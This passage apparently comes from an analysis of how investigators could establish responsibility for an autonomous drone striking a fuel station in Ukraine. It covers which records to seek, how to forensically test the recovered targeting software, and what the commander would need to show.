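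| Mission settings, including route, search area, time limit, permitted target types, match threshold and abort rule | Whether the operators chose one station or allowed a search | Russia, with a possible copy on the drone's computer |
| Software version and training images | What the drone could recognise, and whether testers had examined the same version | Russia, with the installed software on recovered computers |
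| Flight log and camera images | What the drone selected, how high it scored the match, and why it hit the wall | Ukraine, if the memory survived |
| Test results and legal review | Which errors were known, and under what conditions | Russia |
| Reports on earlier flights | What the commander could have learned since May | Russia, and in part Ukraine |

Even without Russian help, investigators could run the recovered software on photographs of the station taken along the drone's approach. This would show whether the software matches the propane tanks, the pumps or a parked car, and how small a change in angle alters the result. The test is useful only if the software came from the drone that exploded or from one running the same version with the same settings. Investigators should copy the memory before switching the computer on, record who has handled it and let outside experts repeat the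 work, because one side in the war is examining the other's weapon.

The date of a test report matters as much as its contents, because a report from August cannot justify a launch in July. Even a good report from July is of little help if it never reached the unit. The version number on the report should match the one on the drone, and the tests should have covered built-up streets as well as open ground.

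Investigators cannot learn from the software what the commander believed about the station. They need the order, the target file or witnesses. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article, calls for rules on incident reporting and for forensic methods that can distinguish intentional from negligent attacks on civilians. Two months after the strike, states meeting in Geneva removed traceability from their report, so investigators cannot use it as a new ground for demanding records such as the order or the target file.

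Russia has reason to withhold its records if they are incriminating and to produce them if they are not. The commander's strongest defence against the charge of deliberately attacking civilians would be a target file from before 6 July with credible evidence that an army unit was refuelling at this station. The commander would still have to explain why it was acceptable to use a drone without a video link, flying among buildings towards a propane tank.
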